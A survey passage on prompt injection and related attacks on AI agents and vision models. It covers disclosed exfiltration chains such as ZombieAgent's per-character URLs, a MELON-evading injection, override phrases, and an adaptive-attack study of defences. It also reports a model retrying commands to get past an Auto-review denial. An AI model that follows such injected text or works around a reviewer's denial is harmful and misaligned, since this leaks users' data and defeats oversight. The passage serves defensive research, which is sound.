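A sign can also interfere with a robot without changing its decision. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, a study from July 2026, searched for text that makes a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Their strongest signs combine demands that are hard to reconcile, such as a moral dilemma, a request for an algorithm and an order to explain before deciding. They measured the effect as a ratio of response times:

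r = L(with sign) / L(without sign)

On 3,000 road photographs with the text added digitally, the four best signs gave response-time ratios of 1.15 to 2.24 on Kimi-VL, 1.81 to 3.11 on Qwen3-VL and 2.25 to 6.96 on Gemma 3, the model on which the researchers had developed the signs. Random text of the same kind barely changed response times (ratios of 0.97 to 1.04), so the content of the signs caused the delay.

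A physical test used a sign printed on A3 paper and placed about 1.9 metres from the camera of a stationary robot in an office. The ratios were 4.74 on Kimi-VL, 2.06 on Qwen3-VL and 2.03 on Gemma 3, each based on three measurements.

The test shows that a printed sign can delay an answer, but the robot was not moving, so it does not show that the delay would cause an accident. In one of the road examples, the model took 8.2 seconds with random text and 47.7 seconds with the optimised sign. Eight seconds is already too slow for steering or emergency braking, and Ling and colleagues note that this slowness has so far given such models little role in safety-critical control. The attack is a more realistic threat to slower decisions, such as planning a route, and a developer can limit it by capping the time or the number of tokens the model may use.

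## How techniques are found, disclosed and taken up by attackers

Nearly everything known about attacks on LLM applications comes from people who looked for flaws to publish. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 study of criminal forums, attributes the vast majority of public reporting on prompt injection to research and to speculation about what attackers might do. Evidence of real attacks is scarcer and harder to interpret.

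### Who finds new techniques

A single independent researcher can cover many products, because the same few mistakes recur in them. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published about one report a day on flaws in AI tools, including the GitHub Copilot chain that ended in code execution. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists ways data can leave such tools, including images, permitted domains and any feature that can make a web request. Even looking up a server's name can leak data, because the name can contain the stolen text.

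Security firms have the staff to build long chains and negotiate with vendors, as Aim Labs did with Microsoft. Vendors usually confirm and fix what these firms report, but the firms also sell protection against the attacks they publish, which is a reason to check how many conditions an attack needs before accepting a firm's description of the danger. Most success rates come from academic papers, because researchers can run an attack hundreds of times on models they control, while a firm usually needs to show only that the attack works.

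Conferences affect when findings become public. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity Labs took control of Perplexity's Comet browser in March 2026 and showed at the Black Hat conference in August that the same class of attack worked on five AI browsers and browser assistants.

Jailbreaks also come from online communities, some of them criminal. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study in which the security company Bitsight examined 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Jailbreaking was the largest AI topic there, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. Skilled members, however, were moving to open-weight models, which they can run on rented servers with no provider to ban them. Some remove the model's safety training, so they no longer need jailbreaks. Removing it doesn't help them with prompt injection,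 because the victim chooses which model reads the attacker's text.

### Competitions

In a competition, many people attack the same target under fixed rules, and the organisers see the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. HackAPrompt, held in 2023, had ten levels. Each level inserted the contestant's text into a developer's prompt, and the contestant had to make the model print a set phrase. The organisers collected more than 600,000 prompts and drew up a list of 29 techniques from them.

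In the 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams first wrote defences for a chatbot with a secret in its system prompt, then tried to extract the secrets of other teams' chatbots. Contestants in both competitions typed directly to the model. LLMail-Inject was closer to indirect injection, because contestants could only send an email and had to make the assistant call a tool.

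Gray Swan, a company that runs public "arenas" for attacking AI systems, held a contest in 2025 with 22 agents and 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 attempts (just over 3%) made an agent break its rules.

Damianakis and Psounis calculated a similar rate for two of the other contests, finding that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and the SaTML contest achieved their objective. This rate doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of success, because contestants typically submit many variations while they work towards one that works. It also counts a successful prompt only once, however often people reuse it. When Gray Swan's organisers turned successful attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents they tested broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

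Damianakis and Psounis found that LLMail-Inject contestants favoured kinds of attack that standard benchmarks rarely include. A developer who tests only against those benchmarks will therefore miss some of the attacks people try when they can see how a defence responds and adapt to it.

### From a paper to a routine test

Scanners let developers run published attacks without reading the papers. In garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, a probe sends the attack and a detector evaluates the reply. garak has two probes for FigStep, the 2023 jailbreak that puts an unfinished list in an image. One uses the full set of images and the other uses a small selection. Both are off by default, so a developer has to select them.

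Passing these probes shows only that a model resists FigStep's particular images. Both probes take their images from a fixed list, and vendors have been able to train against FigStep's layout since 2023. Other layouts, such as Gallivanone and colleagues' flowcharts, can still work.

The probe's labels can also mislead. garak describes the probe's goal as making the model disregard the system prompt, and tags it LLM01, the code for prompt injection in a widely used risk list from the security organisation OWASP. But FigStep is a jailbreak and doesn't need a system prompt to override. A company that counts its scanner's "prompt injection" failures may be counting jailbreaks as well.

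### ZombieAgent, from report to fix

Radware's ZombieAgent, which could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, began as a way around the fix for an earlier Radware attack, ShadowLeak. ShadowLeak used a single email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent add private Gmail data to a web address and open it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security tools on the victim's computer or company network could not detect it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open only addresses it had received, without changing them.

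Zvika Babo of Radware got past the rule against altering web addresses by supplying a separate address in advance for each letter, digit and space. The injected email told ChatGPT to spell out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. ChatGPT never altered an address, and the attacker could read the text from the sequence of requests to the server.

Babo reported the flaw in September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports and rewards for software companies. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026. Users were therefore exposed for about three months after the report, but the details were not public during that time. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that OpenAI did not explain what it had changed.

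Sometimes two companies have to fix flaws to close a chain. Penligent's timeline for ShadowPrompt, a chain that the security company Koi found in Anthropic's Chrome extension, begins with Koi's report to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. Anthropic confirmed the problem the next day and patched the extension on 15 January 2026. The chain also used a flaw in software from another company, Arkose Labs, that let attackers run their own code in a web page. Arkose Labs fixed the flaw on 19 February, and a retest on 24 February completed the process.

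### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

Vendors and researchers disagree more when a finding overlaps with a known problem or needs a further flaw to do harm. Both happened with Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension. An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, had let other browser extensions send Claude any text. In May 2026 Anthropic restricted those extensions to nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

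Manifold Security then discovered that another extension could start these tasks by faking a click, because Anthropic's code did not check whether the click came from a person. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) explains that by default the user still has to approve the task, but it runs silently if the user has chosen "Act without asking". Manifold also found a web address that opens Claude's side panel with the permission checks already off.

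Manifold reported both flaws on 21 May, and Anthropic replied within a day and closed both reports. According to Clubic's *Claude pour Chrome*, Anthropic said it closed them because it was already tracking the fake click as part of ClaudeBleed, and because only the extension itself could create the address that turned off the checks. The researchers objected that Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved by 9 June, although the code was unchanged eight versions later. The Hacker News unpacked the version current on 14 July and found that it still had both flaws.

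Closing a duplicate report is normal practice, but it doesn't justify marking a flaw that can still be exploited as resolved. Anthropic's case is stronger on the second flaw, because an outsider would have to find another flaw before using it. Manifold wanted it fixed because that other flaw might turn up later and remove the last approval step. The warning in Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail* that an extension could read mail without the user approving anything is true only if the user has turned off approvals. Manifold scored the severity at 7.7 out of 10 by default and 9.6 without approvals.

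Bounty programmes also raise the question of whether a model following injected text is itself a flaw. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". If so, a vendor learns little from another example of a model following hidden text, and more from seeing the harm that can result. This would explain why Microsoft opened a case on Rehberger's invisible characters only after a demonstration of theft, and why Google declined to fix invisible text in Gemini.

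CVE numbers fit prompt injection flaws poorly. They help customers identify which version of a program to replace, but users of a hosted assistant have nothing to install, so a vendor can fix a flaw without issuing a number. Microsoft did issue one for EchoLeak after repairing its own servers. CVE counts therefore miss many injections and partly reflect vendors' policies on issuing numbers. Each CVE also covers a particular flaw, and fixing that flaw doesn't remove the model's tendency to follow injected text. GitHub Copilot, for example, received a second CVE for a reported way around the first fix.

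Vendors can argue for fixing flaws silently, since customers don't have to do anything and technical details could help an attacker. But outsiders then can't tell whether the vendor has removed the cause or only blocked one route. In the ShadowLeak case, Babo knew that ChatGPT no longer changed addresses, and that knowledge led to the discovery that this rule was not enough.

When a vendor doesn't fix a flaw, researchers have to decide whether to publish anyway. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that Zenity told Anthropic and OpenAI about attacks on Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas in late 2025 and early 2026, then published them in August 2026 while the flaws were still unpatched. Manifold waited less than two months before publishing. Publication helps attackers, but it also lets users protect themselves. In Manifold's case, users could do so by turning approvals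 back on.

### The cluster of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026 and argued that the flaw was the same each time. Zenity published a fifth finding, AgentForger, that month. Only some of the five were prompt injections.

| Finding | Where the attack enters | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | A fake click starts a built-in task | No, because Anthropic wrote the task's prompt |
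| False memory | An email makes the assistant remember something untrue | Yes |
| Poisoned open model | The model itself is compromised | No, because the attack doesn't depend on text in the context |
| Shifting connectors | The links between an agent and outside services change | Only if the change puts the attacker's instructions in the context |
| AgentForger | A link contains a prompt that ChatGPT runs | Yes, but through an ordinary web flaw |

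Manifold classifies the fake click as indirect prompt injection. The attacker decides what Claude is asked to do, but can only choose among Anthropic's own prompts. Checking that a person clicked would help, but training a model to ignore instructions in data would not.

AgentForger is harder to classify. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) calls it cross-site request forgery, a long-known attack in which a link makes a website act as if the logged-in user had made the request. When an employee clicked the link, ChatGPT's Agent Builder ran the prompt in it. The prompt created an agent, gave it access to the employee's connected accounts, turned off approvals and scheduled it to run every hour. The agent then checked for new tasks in emails from the attacker and emailed back the results.

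AgentForger was both request forgery and prompt injection because, as in Reprompt, the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own request. The attack worked only on a logged-in victim with access to the feature and at least one connected account. OpenAI fixed it on 8 June.

All five cases involve an agent with access to valuable accounts or tools, but this doesn't show that they share a flaw. The July cluster also reflects when the findings were published more than when they were discovered. Manifold had reported its finding in May, and OpenAI had fixed AgentForger before July. Many researchers also prepare for Black Hat in July.

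Findings continued to appear, however. In August, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) described another way to steal data through a coding tool. Text planted in a project by an attacker could make Amazon's Kiro send out sensitive data after the user opened the project and messaged the agent.

### Injections on the public web

Researchers can learn what other people are trying by searching web pages for injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) describes a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and then checked whether each match was addressed to a machine. More than half were not, often because the page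 was a tutorial or an article about injection.

That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight affected pages per million. The search would have missed unusual wording, including an email-style request like EchoLeak's. But the total also includes many injections that nobody would call attacks. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Over half of those were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser does not display.

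To study what the injections were for, the researchers added 3,312 from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than this total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system that reads the page | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
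| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Most of the prompt injections were attempts by websites to keep out or catch automated visitors. Thirteen were attempts to extract data, nine of them for a system prompt and four for other secrets. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

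Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, up to 8% of the time. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The injections were crude and mostly just ordered the model to drop its task, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a message refined against a particular product would succeed.

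Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It selected pages that contained typical phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of the text, and then had people review the results. Many results were pranks, advertising or advice to AI tools on how to summarise a page. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google saw few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

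Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise is a sign of growing interest, but Google did not publish the counts, so it could represent a handful of extra pages or a great many. Both studies also used the same archive, which omits most social media and cannot contain the emails, invitations and private documents that carried the best-known attacks on products.

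The security company Forcepoint searched for malicious cases in the same period and published ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one with a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full instructions for the payment. Forcepoint calls it a weaponised payload, meaning its author intended immediate use. The detail suggests intent, but it doesn't show that any agent paid. Another injection was written to obtain a secret key and mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of an exercise.

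Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same wording on several domains, however, and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues' data suggest a simpler explanation, that people copy injections from each other. In their collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and one of these, an instruction to repeat a fixed text endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts.

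### Criminal tools and real attackers

Other evidence points more directly to fraud. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page for "military glasses", which it described in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The page contained hidden text, aimed at any AI system reviewing the advertisement, saying that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such text fooling a working review system. It rated the severity of injections by the attacker's intent because it could rarely see whether they succeeded. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

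Microsoft (2026) describes attempts to change assistants' stored memory through links that contain a prompt, as in Reprompt. Most major assistants accept such links, so the technique doesn't require a new technical flaw.

At least one state-aligned group has used prompt injection against defenders. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the group put text about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The text was presumably meant to make the tools refuse to continue. If so, the attackers were exploiting safety training, which most jailbreaks try to get around.

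Criminals can also buy injection tools. Proofpoint found sellers on underground forums offering them from about $150 a month, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions, all routes that researchers had demonstrated earlier. Criminals also plan to put hidden instructions in online advertisements, so that an agent could encounter them on an otherwise legitimate website.

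Proofpoint calls the tools experimental. In one sample PDF, the instruction to send out spreadsheets was in a part of the file that an agent might never read. The file contained no malicious code, so an antivirus check found nothing wrong with it. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand for injections, but they aren't evidence that buyers have succeeded with them.

Bitsight's forum study has the same limitation. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose 67% between February and August 2026. The figure doesn't separate the three topics, and it measures only discussion. Forum members may also discuss agents because they use them, not because they target them. One member had used a browser agent to break into a company's account on Notion, a document-sharing service.

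Attackers also use add-ons for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* describes how the antivirus company ESET surveyed 900,000 "skills", small packages that extend what an agent can do. The number that ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. Some override the user's instructions, but others download conventional malware, so not all of them are prompt injections.

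### Attempts and confirmed harm

Forcepoint, Unit 42, Zscaler, Proofpoint, Bitsight and ESET all sell security products or services, and Unit 42's article lists its company's products before presenting the evidence. Their examples are still useful because readers can judge for themselves what a hidden payment instruction is for. Their commercial interest matters more when they make forecasts. Google sells AI products and so has some reason to present the danger as manageable, but it also expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

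These companies documented tools for sale and attempted attacks, but no victim who had lost money or data to an injection. Microsoft found no affected customers in the EchoLeak case, and Penligent found no public evidence of mass exploitation of ShadowPrompt. Freysa did pay out $47,000, but it was a public game in which players tried to win the money.

The lack of known victims is only moderate evidence that there are few. An attack like ShadowLeak leaves no trace on the victim's computer, and a person whose assistant leaked an email may never find out. Attacks may also be rare because, as Proofpoint suggests, criminals have little incentive to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. This view deserves some weight, since Proofpoint sells protection against injections and would gain more by saying that the attacks had already become common. Proofpoint expects the incentive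 to grow as criminals find more AI applications worth attacking.

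## Filters and model training as defences

Vendors have mostly responded to prompt injection by trying to detect the attacker's text before the model reads it, or by training the model to ignore it. For Maria's assistant, a classifier could check each email before it enters the context, and the model's developer could train it to treat everything in an email as information. Damianakis and Psounis observe that even the researchers who design such methods present them as mitigations, not fixes.

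### Classifying the input

An input classifier scores how likely a piece of untrusted text is to be an injection, and the application blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on both ordinary prompts and known attacks. Google sells a similar service, Model Armor.

A developer can add such a classifier without changing the main model, and it catches text that resembles the attacks it was trained on. It fails when an injection reads like ordinary office prose, as the EchoLeak email did. Lowering the threshold catches more of these emails but also blocks more legitimate ones. Stripping unusual characters helps only when the attacker has used them to hide text.

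### Marking text and training the model to respect the marks

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Both are easy to add because they change only the prompt. But the instruction to respect the markers is also just text in the context, so the model may not follow it. Repeating the request doesn't stop an attacker who presents the malicious action as a step that the request requires.

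Training can strengthen the effect of the marks. In instruction hierarchy training, the developer shows the model conflicts between instructions of different rank and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. In the vendors' rankings, as Damianakis and Psounis summarise them, the trainer's hard rules rank above even the system prompt, while tool results, retrieved documents, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. The training works best when the rank of a text is clear, and less well when an attacker imitates a higher rank or when the user has asked the assistant to act on something in an email.

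StruQ, short for structured queries, puts the instruction and the data in separate fields marked by reserved tokens, and removes those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. Its developers then trained the model on data with instructions planted in it, where the correct answer ignores the planted text. SecAlign adds a wrong answer to each example and trains the model to prefer the right one. It minimises a standard loss for learning from preferences:

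L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is a context that contains an injection, y⁺ is an answer to the user's request and y⁻ is an answer to the injection. π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely than before training. Meta SecAlign is an open-weight successor. Developers train all of these models on injections they thought of themselves, and the LLMail-Inject contest has already shown how much better Meta SecAlign does on those than on others.

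### Reading activations and setting hidden tests

Some detectors examine the model's internal state instead of the text. TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it reads the untrusted data, and flags a shift that suggests it has taken up a new task. Attention Tracker checks whether the model's attention has moved away from the original instruction. Ye and colleagues' results on role confusion suggest that such signals exist. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a developer using a closed model has to rely on the vendor. A legitimate request in an email, such as the one from Anna that Maria wants carried out, may produce the same shift as an attack.

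Other detectors rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request.

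### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most of these methods had near-zero attack success rates when their developers published them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. They propose a text, score the defended system's response, keep the most promising candidates and revise them. The team used three versions:

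- The search attack has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, while another model rates each result from 1 to 10. It stops after 800 queries.
- The reinforcement learning attack lets an attacking model revise its text over five rounds, in 32 sessions per example, and updates the model's weights according to its scores.
- The gradient attack, GCG, uses the target's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The team ran it against only one defence.

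Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do office tasks and the tool results contain attacker text. The table covers seven, and the results for Meta SecAlign follow it. The static attack in the table is AgentDojo's fixed template. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent still completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
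|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, allowed 5% of static attacks and 96% of search attacks. The training did slow the attacker, as successful searches needed a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the Llama model that Meta SecAlign is based on. StruQ failed in every case tested, mostly because the attacking model learned to imitate system-level messages. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker redefined the terms of the original task and got the model to do a different one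 with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Two further defences target jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text, optimised against known attacks, to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on harmful requests. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO.

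MELON was easier to defeat when the attacking model had a description of the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because by chance it found texts that triggered the tool call only in the real run. With the description, the attacking model soon wrote instructions that told the agent to behave normally if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

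Nasr and colleagues conclude that marking text, or spotlighting, gives no more robustness than an undefended model. That holds for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The difference may be partly luck, because the test used only 80 examples and the search varied a lot from run to run. They also write that all the filters substantially reduced the agent's usefulness, but PromptGuard reduced it by only two percentage points on Gemini, though it also stopped very little. PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but with it the Gemini agent failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do.

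### The human red team

The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for a tool result and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, without being told whether a defence was active. They produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with one run of a program. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

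The success rates per submission are much lower, and on five of the six models they were higher with PromptGuard than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 24% of submissions succeeded with the filter and 9% without it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly help the attacker, so the difference more likely reflects who submitted what, and how often they resubmitted a text that worked. Such rates are therefore weak evidence of how strong a defence is.

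Models may now be stronger attackers than people. In 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

### Why static test sets overstate protection

The problem is clearest with GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, the fixed template never worked on that model, but an adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. If a developer put any filter in front of GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the template, every attack would fail, but they would have failed without the filter too.

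One problem is that developers train and test their defences on published attacks, so a good score may show only that the defence has learned those attacks. In most uses of machine learning, doing well on familiar cases is still useful because future cases will resemble them, but attackers choose cases that don't.

Static tests also become less useful as models improve. NeuralTrust, a security company, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted essentially every known attack in OpenAI's test of connected services. On a newer set of attacks, the same model failed 27% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. OpenAI has since dropped the connected services test because recent models' scores are too close to perfect to be informative.

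Adaptive tests can also mislead. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacking models learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which raised its score without showing any real weakness, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. A defence that withstands one adaptive attacker may also still fail against another.

How much the results matter to Maria depends on who emails her. The search attack on the filters received their confidence scores after each attempt, which an outsider sending an email would not see. But an attacker can often buy the same product and test attacks on a private account. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web were mostly copies of a few templates, which a filter trained on known attacks should catch. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such unsophisticated attempts.

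### Reading the text out of an image

The obvious defence for images is to extract the words with text-recognition software and give them to a text classifier. Injected text in a plain screenshot then becomes as easy to inspect as typed text, but the classifier still has the weaknesses described above. FigStep exposed another weakness. The classifiers that Gong and colleagues tried let through most of the extracted texts, because half a request or an empty list doesn't look dangerous. Attacks that use symbols or pictures may leave no revealing words to extract.

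Safety training on images addresses the model's response instead, and Azulay and colleagues argue that developers should make vision a main focus of this training. FigStep's low success rates on several recent models suggest that developers have made progress on plain requests. But visual ciphers still succeeded on models that refuse FigStep, so the training also has to cover requests that the model must work out rather than simply read.

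### QuISE: replacing the words in the picture

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, August 2026) proposed a defence against false labels, such as the word "iPod" on an apple. It first examined what makes such a label work. On 600 attacked images, two models answered 57% of questions correctly. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the label raised this only to 65%. Deleting the label or changing its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% for images without a label.

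QuISE therefore changes the meaning. It works in four steps and needs no access to the model's internals:

1. The model lists the text it sees in the image, and text-recognition software locates it.
2. The model picks out the text that could affect its answer to the user's question.
3. The software makes two copies of the image and replaces that text with different words in each. The model has first checked that these words have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
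4. The model answers the question for both copies.

If y₁ and y₂ are the answers for the two copies and y₀ is the answer for the original image, the final answer is

ŷ = y₁ if y₁ and y₂ are valid and y₁ = y₂; otherwise ŷ = y₀

The comparison preserves text that the user's question depends on. If the user asks what a street sign says, the two copies should produce different answers because their signs differ, so QuISE keeps the original.

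Lu and colleagues tested 8,558 attacked images on each of four models. The recovery rate is the share of attack-caused errors that QuISE corrected. The harm rate is the share of answers that were right despite the attack but became wrong with QuISE.

| Model | Correct under attack | Correct with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
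| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

These gains are large compared with those of the best earlier method for such models, which asks the model to look for suspicious text before answering and recovered only 19% to 29% of the errors. The hardest set of attacks, in which a model writes the misleading text itself, still left InternVL3.5 wrong on 61% of questions.

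The harm rate counts only attacked images, so it doesn't measure QuISE's main drawback, which is worse performance on questions about the text in ordinary images. On these questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score, a loss that would affect users who photograph documents. With one edited copy instead of two, it kept only 40%. Deleting the suspicious text defended slightly better than QuISE, by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points on the three open models, but performance on text-reading questions was 37 to 42 points lower. When the question had nothing to do with text in the image, QuISE did no harm in 9,006 answers. However, it makes the model do several jobs for every question, which adds time and expense.

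Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about QuISE. QuISE relies on the model to identify which text could influence it, so an attacker might write a label that the model classifies as irrelevant. That label would appear in both copies, and the model could give the same wrong answer for each. QuISE is also a defence for questions with short, comparable answers, and Lu and colleagues did not test it on typographic jailbreaks or on injections that tell an agent what to do.

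### Classifying the output

An output classifier checks the model's answer and withholds it if it contains forbidden material. It can do this whether the request arrived as typed text, a mirrored image or a row of symbols, as long as the answer is in plain words. That is why a small classifier did well against Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher. An attacker can counter this by asking for an encoded answer too, but the model must then be able to both decode the request and encode a useful reply.

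Such a classifier usually finds nothing to flag in an injected action, so some agents have a second model review their actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an Auto-review function checks certain commands before they run outside a restricted environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what models do just after this function denies a request. Although there was no attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. If a reviewer judges each command separately, every retry is another chance for it to approve a command it should deny.

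### Rates published for current models

Vendors now publish prompt injection success rates for many of their new models, and the rates have fallen fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported rates of 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

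Those figures come from different tests. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the newer one with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security, after Claude models had nearly saturated the older one. On the same test, the rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, both within 15 attempts.

OpenAI uses attacks from Gray Swan too, but a different selection.

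| Model | Test and publisher | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | 15 | None reported | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | 15 | None reported | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | 15 | None reported | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | 15 | Not specified | 27.0% |
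| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red (OpenAI) | Average per query | Not specified | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use (Anthropic) | Not specified | Off | 3.70% |
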